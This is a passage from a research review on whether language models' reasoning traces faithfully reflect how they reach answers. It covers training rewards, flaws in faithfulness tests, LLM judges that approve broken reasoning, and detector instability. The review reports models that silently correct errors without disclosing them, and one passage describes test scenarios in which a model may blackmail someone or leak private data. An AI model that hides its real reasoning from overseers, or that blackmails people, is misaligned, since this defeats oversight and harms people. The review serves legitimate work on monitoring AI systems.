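Each reward improved its own target and harmed the other. Training on the sum of the two rewards left the model worse than the original on both accuracy and hints. Using RL for agreement and then fine-tuning separately on correct answers, with the learning signal restricted to the answer text, recovered most of both gains. The differences are small, though, and two of the four test sets have only 120 and 202 questions.

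Sivakumaran and colleagues count higher sensitivity to added mistakes as an improvement, so their evaluation favors models that follow errors, even though their reward does not involve errors. Their combined method also reduced phrases such as "Wait" from about 4.2 to 3.8 per trace, which they welcome because it makes traces easier to follow. But these phrases often precede a correction, and experiments by von Recum and colleagues suggest that models recover less well without them.

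The separate fine-tuning adjusts the answer without adjusting the reasoning, which could strengthen the direct route from question to answer that Jia and colleagues try to weaken. Any damage was limited in these tests, since the model still depended on its trace more than the original did.

Rewards for reasoning and for right answers do not always conflict. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded both in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, using a method called verifiable process supervision. They first taught a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could pick out each claim and check it. They then trained the model with RL, giving it one reward for the final answer and another for the share of its claims that were true.

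The method was tested on GSM8K with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The table compares the method with RL that rewards the answer alone. Both versions started from the same fixed format.

| Reward | Right answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answers that match the trace's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Answer and checked claims | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

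The gap was larger in chess. After RL that rewarded only good moves, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters chose the move that its own analysis rated highest in only 31% of positions. With the additional reward, it did so in 98.5% of positions and played equally well. This fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that rewarding final answers can make traces less coherent.

The outcomes probably differ because the rewards measure different things. Listeners can agree on a wrong answer, and a clear but mistaken trace may lead them to agree more easily than a complicated correct one. A true intermediate claim usually helps a model reach the right answer. A reward for correct answers is therefore easier to combine with a reward for true claims than with a reward for agreement.

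### What a combined objective would reward

Some of these objectives are incompatible when a single step is altered. The table shows how each would apply to a model that has just read "4 × 3 = 14" in its own trace.

| Objective | Answers 6 | Answers 8 without comment | States the correction and answers 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | Favours it | Penalises it | Leaves no room for it |
| LIFT | Keeps it as training data | Usually discards it | Usually discards it |
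| RL from flawed traces or failed attempts | Penalises it | Rewards it | Rewards it equally |

No weighting of CSR against RL from flawed traces resolves this, because one rewards the model for leaving the answer 8 and the other for returning to it. At best they would settle on a compromise. But a developer can reward different behaviour for different steps, as the earlier distinction between steps that a model can and can't check suggests. For Ana's problem, the training set could contain three kinds of trace:

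- In a trace with the false product "4 × 3 = 14", the model earns the full reward if it answers 8 and names the error, and less if it answers 8 without comment.
- In a trace where the model looked up the price, the experimenter changes "The shop lists pens at $3" to $4. The model earns the reward for answering $4, because four pens now cost $16.
- In an unaltered trace, the model earns the reward for answering 8 and loses some of it if it "corrects" a step that was right.

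The unaltered traces are essential because, without them, the model could do well by objecting to every calculation. The results from training on failed attempts show that some excess distrust develops even without a reward for objections. The traces with an altered price keep the model from learning to always return to the answer it would have given without the change. A program can generate all three kinds for arithmetic because it can compute the right answer to each.

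None of the training studies described here rewards a model both for stating its corrections and for relying on steps it can't check. Verifiable process supervision comes closest because it rewards true steps together with right answers, but its main experiments don't test what the model does after an injected error. Jia and Mu's judge gave very different counts of silent corrections depending on its instructions, and a reward based on such a judge would train the model to fit the wording of those instructions. If the fixed format used in verifiable process supervision had a place for corrections, a program could instead check that the model had identified the wrong line and replaced it with a true one.

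CoT Gradient could be added to this because it changes the learning step, not the reward. Jia and colleagues note that their methods could in principle work with new rewards. CoT Gradient might encourage the model to make a correction in the trace instead of silently in the answer, though they tested it only with rewards for right answers or passed tests.

Noticing the error may be the harder obstacle. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters struggled to monitor their own reasoning as they wrote it, and solved fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was. Inserting an outside signal of uncertainty into the trace did steer them away from wrong paths. The paper therefore recommends leaving detection to an external monitor and recovery to the model. A developer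 could then reward the model for responding to a warning and recording the correction, which is easier than finding the mistake unaided. The trace would show that the monitor had found the error, so an overseer would not mistake the correction for evidence that the model can check itself.

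## How reliable the tests are

A developer who rewards a model for its score on a test rewards anything that raises the score. If the test counts copying as reasoning, training on it will encourage copying. The same flaw would mislead an overseer who uses the test to decide whether to trust a model's traces.

### A last line that gives away the answer

The worked solutions in GSM8K end with a line such as "The answer is 8". Garcia (2026) showed in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this line can decide an experiment's outcome. Garcia divided each solution into thirds, damaged one third by changing its numbers and operators, then gave a model the whole solution and asked for the answer. With intact solutions, the small model Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% of questions right. Damage to the first or middle third made no difference, but damage to the last third cut accuracy to 21%.

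Damaging the last third of the reasoning also damaged the answer line, so the large loss that followed doesn't show that the model depends on the last steps. When Garcia removed only that line and kept every step, the loss from damaging the last third fell from 76 percentage points to 4. The largest loss, about 6 points, now came from damage to the middle. The 76-point figure appears to come from 100 questions and the 4-point figure from 300, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

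Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The table gives the same model's accuracy.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered much more than the reasoning, and its position also mattered. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the trace, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

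Larger Qwen 2.5 models followed the wrong final line less often, 6% of the time at 14 billion parameters and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia's headline figure for the 7-billion-parameter model is 100%, but it comes from a version with a stronger final line, so comparing it with the 1% exaggerates the effect of size. Size is not the only factor, since two other models with about 14 billion parameters followed the wrong line 30% and 48% of the time.

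Small models do sometimes use their reasoning, despite these results. Garcia let two Qwen models write their own traces and asked for the answer after the first step. At that point, the models could give fewer than 5% of the answers they eventually got right. They needed the later steps while writing, but a model that reads a finished trace can copy its last line.

Garcia presents one of these experiments as a repeat of Lanham and colleagues' method. But in Lanham and colleagues' added-mistake test, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so no old answer line remained. Jia and Mu also deleted the rest of the trace. The problem mainly affects experiments that give the model a complete trace, or one that still states the right result, as Akter and colleagues' altered line "20 + 8 = 12" does.

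Garcia recommends three controls:

- **Ask the question without a trace.** Accuracy must be clearly higher with the trace than without it. Otherwise the model may be answering from the question alone, and its resistance to damage reveals nothing about the trace.
- **Describe the trace's format.** Experimenters should report where the trace states the final answer. If it is always in the same place, they should repeat the test without it.
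- **Test every position.** Garcia wrote 60 problems whose solutions define the important quantities early and never restate the answer. Damage to the first third cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini from 80% to 3%, while damage to the last third left it at 70%. An experimenter who edited only the last steps would have concluded that the trace hardly mattered.

The question about Ana's pens would fail the check in which a model answers without a reasoning trace, because any current model can answer 8 immediately. Getting the same answer after injecting an error therefore doesn't show whether the model read the error. Even a question that passes this check can leave that unclear if the model may keep writing after the edit, because it can start again from the question and work out the answer in the new text.

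### Edits that the model would not have written

A model may ignore an inserted sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning, even if the model's reasoning normally affects what it does. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this in fictional scenarios where a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that might discourage such behaviour, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other reasoning traces had little effect on average. They then had the model generate many candidate sentences at the same point and inserted ones that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

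The sentences may have differed in more than their origin. A sentence the model writes for a particular point can refer to details of the situation, which may make it more persuasive than a general remark about ethics. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a small effect as proof that a trace has no influence on the answer.

Deleting a step can also mislead, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, then compared the model's decisions with and without it. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had more effect, which the researchers did not see when they removed each sentence only once.

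Injected errors are almost always text the model would not have written itself, since a capable model hardly ever writes "4 × 3 = 14". Experimenters can get more natural errors by sampling many attempts at harder questions and keeping the model's own mistakes. This could change the results substantially, because Phan and colleagues' models often recovered from inserted errors but seldom from their own.

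### Consistent outputs and inner workings

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that tests of this kind check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, and so do not measure faithfulness. A model could produce its answer by one internal process and its explanation by another, and the two could still match. The paper concludes that researchers should call these tests, including the measure it proposes, tests of self-consistency.

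They were also the first to run existing tests on the same 11 open models. For LLaMA 2-7B on a single task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On every example of that task, GPT-2, an old and weak model, failed the added-mistake test, which measures sensitivity, and passed the paraphrase test, which measures invariance. It did both because, like the program that always prints "8", it kept its answer whatever happened to the trace.

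Disagreement between the tests is not enough to prove the objection. One test measures whether a trace mentions a cue and another measures whether the answer depends on the trace, so a model can reasonably pass one and fail the other. The scores are also noisy, since each comes from 100 examples and they varied widely between repeated runs. A better check would compare the tests' results with cases where the true reason for an answer is known.

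Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built test cases by giving models false facts. Suppose one copy of a model is given the false fact that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which choosing at random would do half the time.

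Across four tasks and two models, the added-mistake test chose the faithful explanation 41–60% of the time. The paraphrase test did so 51–61% of the time and was significantly better than chance in five of the eight cases. These results are discouraging, but the setting was artificial. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and usually supplied the false facts in the prompt. They also found signs that, in one task, the models often did not adopt those facts.

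They also report that graded scores work far better than yes-or-no verdicts, which often identified the faithful explanation less than 10% of the time. Ties probably account for most of that gap, because the formula counts a comparison as an error when both explanations pass a yes-or-no test or both fail.

A test can even rank models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues compared two models that differed in how often their traces mentioned a hint. One of their measures of faithfulness was how much the answer shifted when they removed the trace. The two models' scores on this measure differed significantly, but the model that mentioned the hint less often scored better. Measures based on gradients, which require access to the network, ranked the models correctly.

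### Mechanisms that behave alike

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, turned the objection about outputs into a theorem. It concerns detectors, programs that judge whether a trace is faithful. Suppose that a detector sees only how a model responds to a fixed set of interventions. Let R(M) be the full list of responses from a mechanism M, and let g be the detector's rule for turning such a list into a score. For two mechanisms M₁ and M₂,

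> if R(M₁) = R(M₂), then g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂))

The proof is that the detector receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same score. A larger detector or more data from the same interventions would not help.

The checked chain from Ana's example recomputes a wrong cost without writing out the correction. If the experimenter only replaces the 12 with other numbers, the chain gives the same answers as a mechanism that never reads the trace.

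The theorem applies only to the interventions that the experimenter has chosen. Adding another can distinguish between models that the original ones could not. For instance, Phan and colleagues hid the question, so a model that never read the trace would have had nothing to work from.

Experimenters with access to activations, the numbers inside the network, can run further interventions. If a mechanism checks the written cost, some activations must represent whether the check succeeded. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter could copy those activations from a run where the trace has the correct 12 into a run where it has 14. The checking mechanism should then accept the 14 and answer 6, while a mechanism that never read the trace would still answer 8.

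*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers know in advance which answer each internal change should produce. They also run a standard behavioural test on the same questions to measure how much the two methods disagree. A switch to the predicted answer is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any disruption could cause.

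Analysis of a model's internal computation can also reveal things that don't show in the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a map of that computation showed that the model had invented a plausible derivation for an answer it had been given, though nothing in the text indicated this.

But examining activations doesn't settle every case. Someone has to find the part of the network that represents the check, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Two mechanisms can also produce the same results under every internal intervention anyone has tried, in which case the theorem applies again. And outside researchers can't look inside closed models.

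### Detectors that change their verdicts

Mohammad and colleagues also judge detectors by the standard used for models in this field. A detector should give the same verdict after a change that doesn't affect the trace's faithfulness, such as a translation, and a different verdict after a change that makes a faithful trace unfaithful. They tested five existing types of detector and their own, SIFT, which tracks how a model's internal activity develops over a trace.

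Paraphrasing a trace changed the existing detectors' verdicts 29–36% of the time. It changed SIFT's verdicts only 8% of the time, but SIFT gave no verdict on about half of all traces. The existing detectors also did worse on unfamiliar material. One trained on models' responses to edited traces ranked a faithful trace above an unfaithful one 85% of the time on data like its training data, but only 57% of the time across languages.

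The paper's main finding is that over 80% of the detectors' instability comes from random seeds, which set a detector's starting point and the order of its training data. The researchers measured this by training each detector four times and counting how often the copies disagreed about the same trace. But their detailed figures support the finding for only one of the six detectors, where seeds account for 82% of the instability. For the other five, including SIFT, seeds account for 27–30%, so most of the instability came from the changes to the traces. In four cases the share is exactly 30%, which is odd for separate measurements.

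Mohammad and colleagues therefore advise training several copies of a detector and averaging their scores, which is still sensible. On their combined measure of stability and sensitivity, an ensemble of four simpler detectors scored 0.71, almost the same as SIFT's 0.72. However, the seeds affect only the detector, so the finding doesn't show how much a model's own answers vary between attempts.

### Judges that approve broken reasoning

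Many experiments rely on a language model to judge the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) audits such judges in a published metric that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the steps. The researchers took 720 correct solutions to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged versions of each with simple text edits. The table shows how often three judges approved each version. R1-distill is the judge that the metric's creators specified.

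| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, right answer | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Reasoning intact, wrong answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the reasoning | 25% | 54% | 62% |

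A wrong number in the middle of a solution did not affect any judge's verdict. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a wrong final answer, but did so less often when the same wrong number also appeared in the reasoning. A judge that checked the mathematics should reject those solutions more often, since they contain more errors. These two judges seem to have checked mainly whether the answer matched the reasoning.

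A solution with one changed number looks like a silent correction, because it states a wrong number and then continues with the right one. In Ana's case it would read "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 12 = 8". The judges approved such solutions as readily as unaltered ones, so a judge that only decides whether the reasoning is sound is unlikely to catch a model that fixes an error without reporting it.

Two judges preferred the more thoroughly corrupted version, and leniency doesn't explain that preference. A lenient reader might still excuse the changed number as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used it. The audit did not include the strongest available judges, but the paper cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which frontier models rated as flawless up to half of solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning.

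The judge therefore now adds little to the metric. Requiring its approval lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models, but by only 4.1 points for a newer one. A judge that overlooks broken steps can't establish that newer models reason better, though they may well do so. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes such a metric publish how its judge responds to known errors and report the score with and without the judge.

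### A test for Ana's pens

A test built around Ana's purchase could avoid most of these problems, mainly by giving her a longer shopping list with items as simple as 4 pens at $3. The model should be able to do each multiplication separately but not work out her change without writing anything down. Experimenters can check both by asking for each multiplication separately and by asking for the final answer immediately. Stronger models would need a longer list. Lengthening the list also gives the trace enough steps to edit at the beginning, middle and end.

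The experimenters then prepare pairs of edits, with one change to ignore and one to heed. In the question, they reword a sentence or replace the $20 note with a $50 note. In the trace, they reword a correct step or change a price that the model had to look up. They also inject the error "4 × 3 = 14". Unedited traces are just as important, because a test with only wrong steps rewards a model for distrusting everything, as does a test with only wrong cues. After each edit to a trace, the experimenters delete everything after it, including any answer line, and let the model continue.

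Each version of the reasoning needs to be sampled repeatedly. If a model is right about half the time, the share of right answers in 20 continuations has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between an edited and an unedited version has a standard error of about 16. With 100 continuations, these fall to 5 and 7 points. Averaging over 200 questions reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1 point, even with 20 continuations per version. That is precise enough to measure an edit's average effect on a model, but not to identify which questions it affected.

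A program can do all the scoring. The answer score is the share of answers that match the target function, reported separately for each kind of edit. For the injected error, the experimenters also count how often the model gives the exact answer the error implies, because other wrong answers may have other causes.

The disclosure score consists of two rates: how often the model names and corrects the false line, and how often it reports an error where there is none. Measuring these rates probably requires a judge, and Jia and Mu found that the wording of a judge's instructions can change the result drastically. The experimenters should therefore tell the judge which line they changed and test it on pairs of continuations, each with an original that states a correction and an edited copy. Deleting the sentence that names the error should change the verdict, but rewording it should not.

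The next table shows how some simple strategies would do. It leaves out the other items on the list for readability. In the looked-up price column, the question doesn't state the price, and the experimenter has changed it from $3 to $4 in the trace.

| Strategy | Reworded question | $50 note | "4 × 3 = 14" | Looked-up price | Reports the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right response | 8 | 38 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
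| Always answers 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | No |
| Never reads the trace | 8 | 38 | 8 | A guess | No |
| Follows every step | 8 | 38 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Corrects silently | 8 | 38 | 8 | 4 | No |

The four columns of answers are the same whether a model gives the right response or silently corrects the error, so the test needs a separate score for whether the model discloses the correction. A model that objected to every step could also match the first row, and only its responses to the unedited traces would show this.

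Some strategies would still look the same. A model could compare each product with its own calculation, or it could take the prices from the trace and redo every product without using the written results. If it didn't mention the error, its answers would be the same either way, and only the activations could show which strategy it used. Both strategies would pose the same problem for an overseer reading the trace, because the false line would remain uncorrected.
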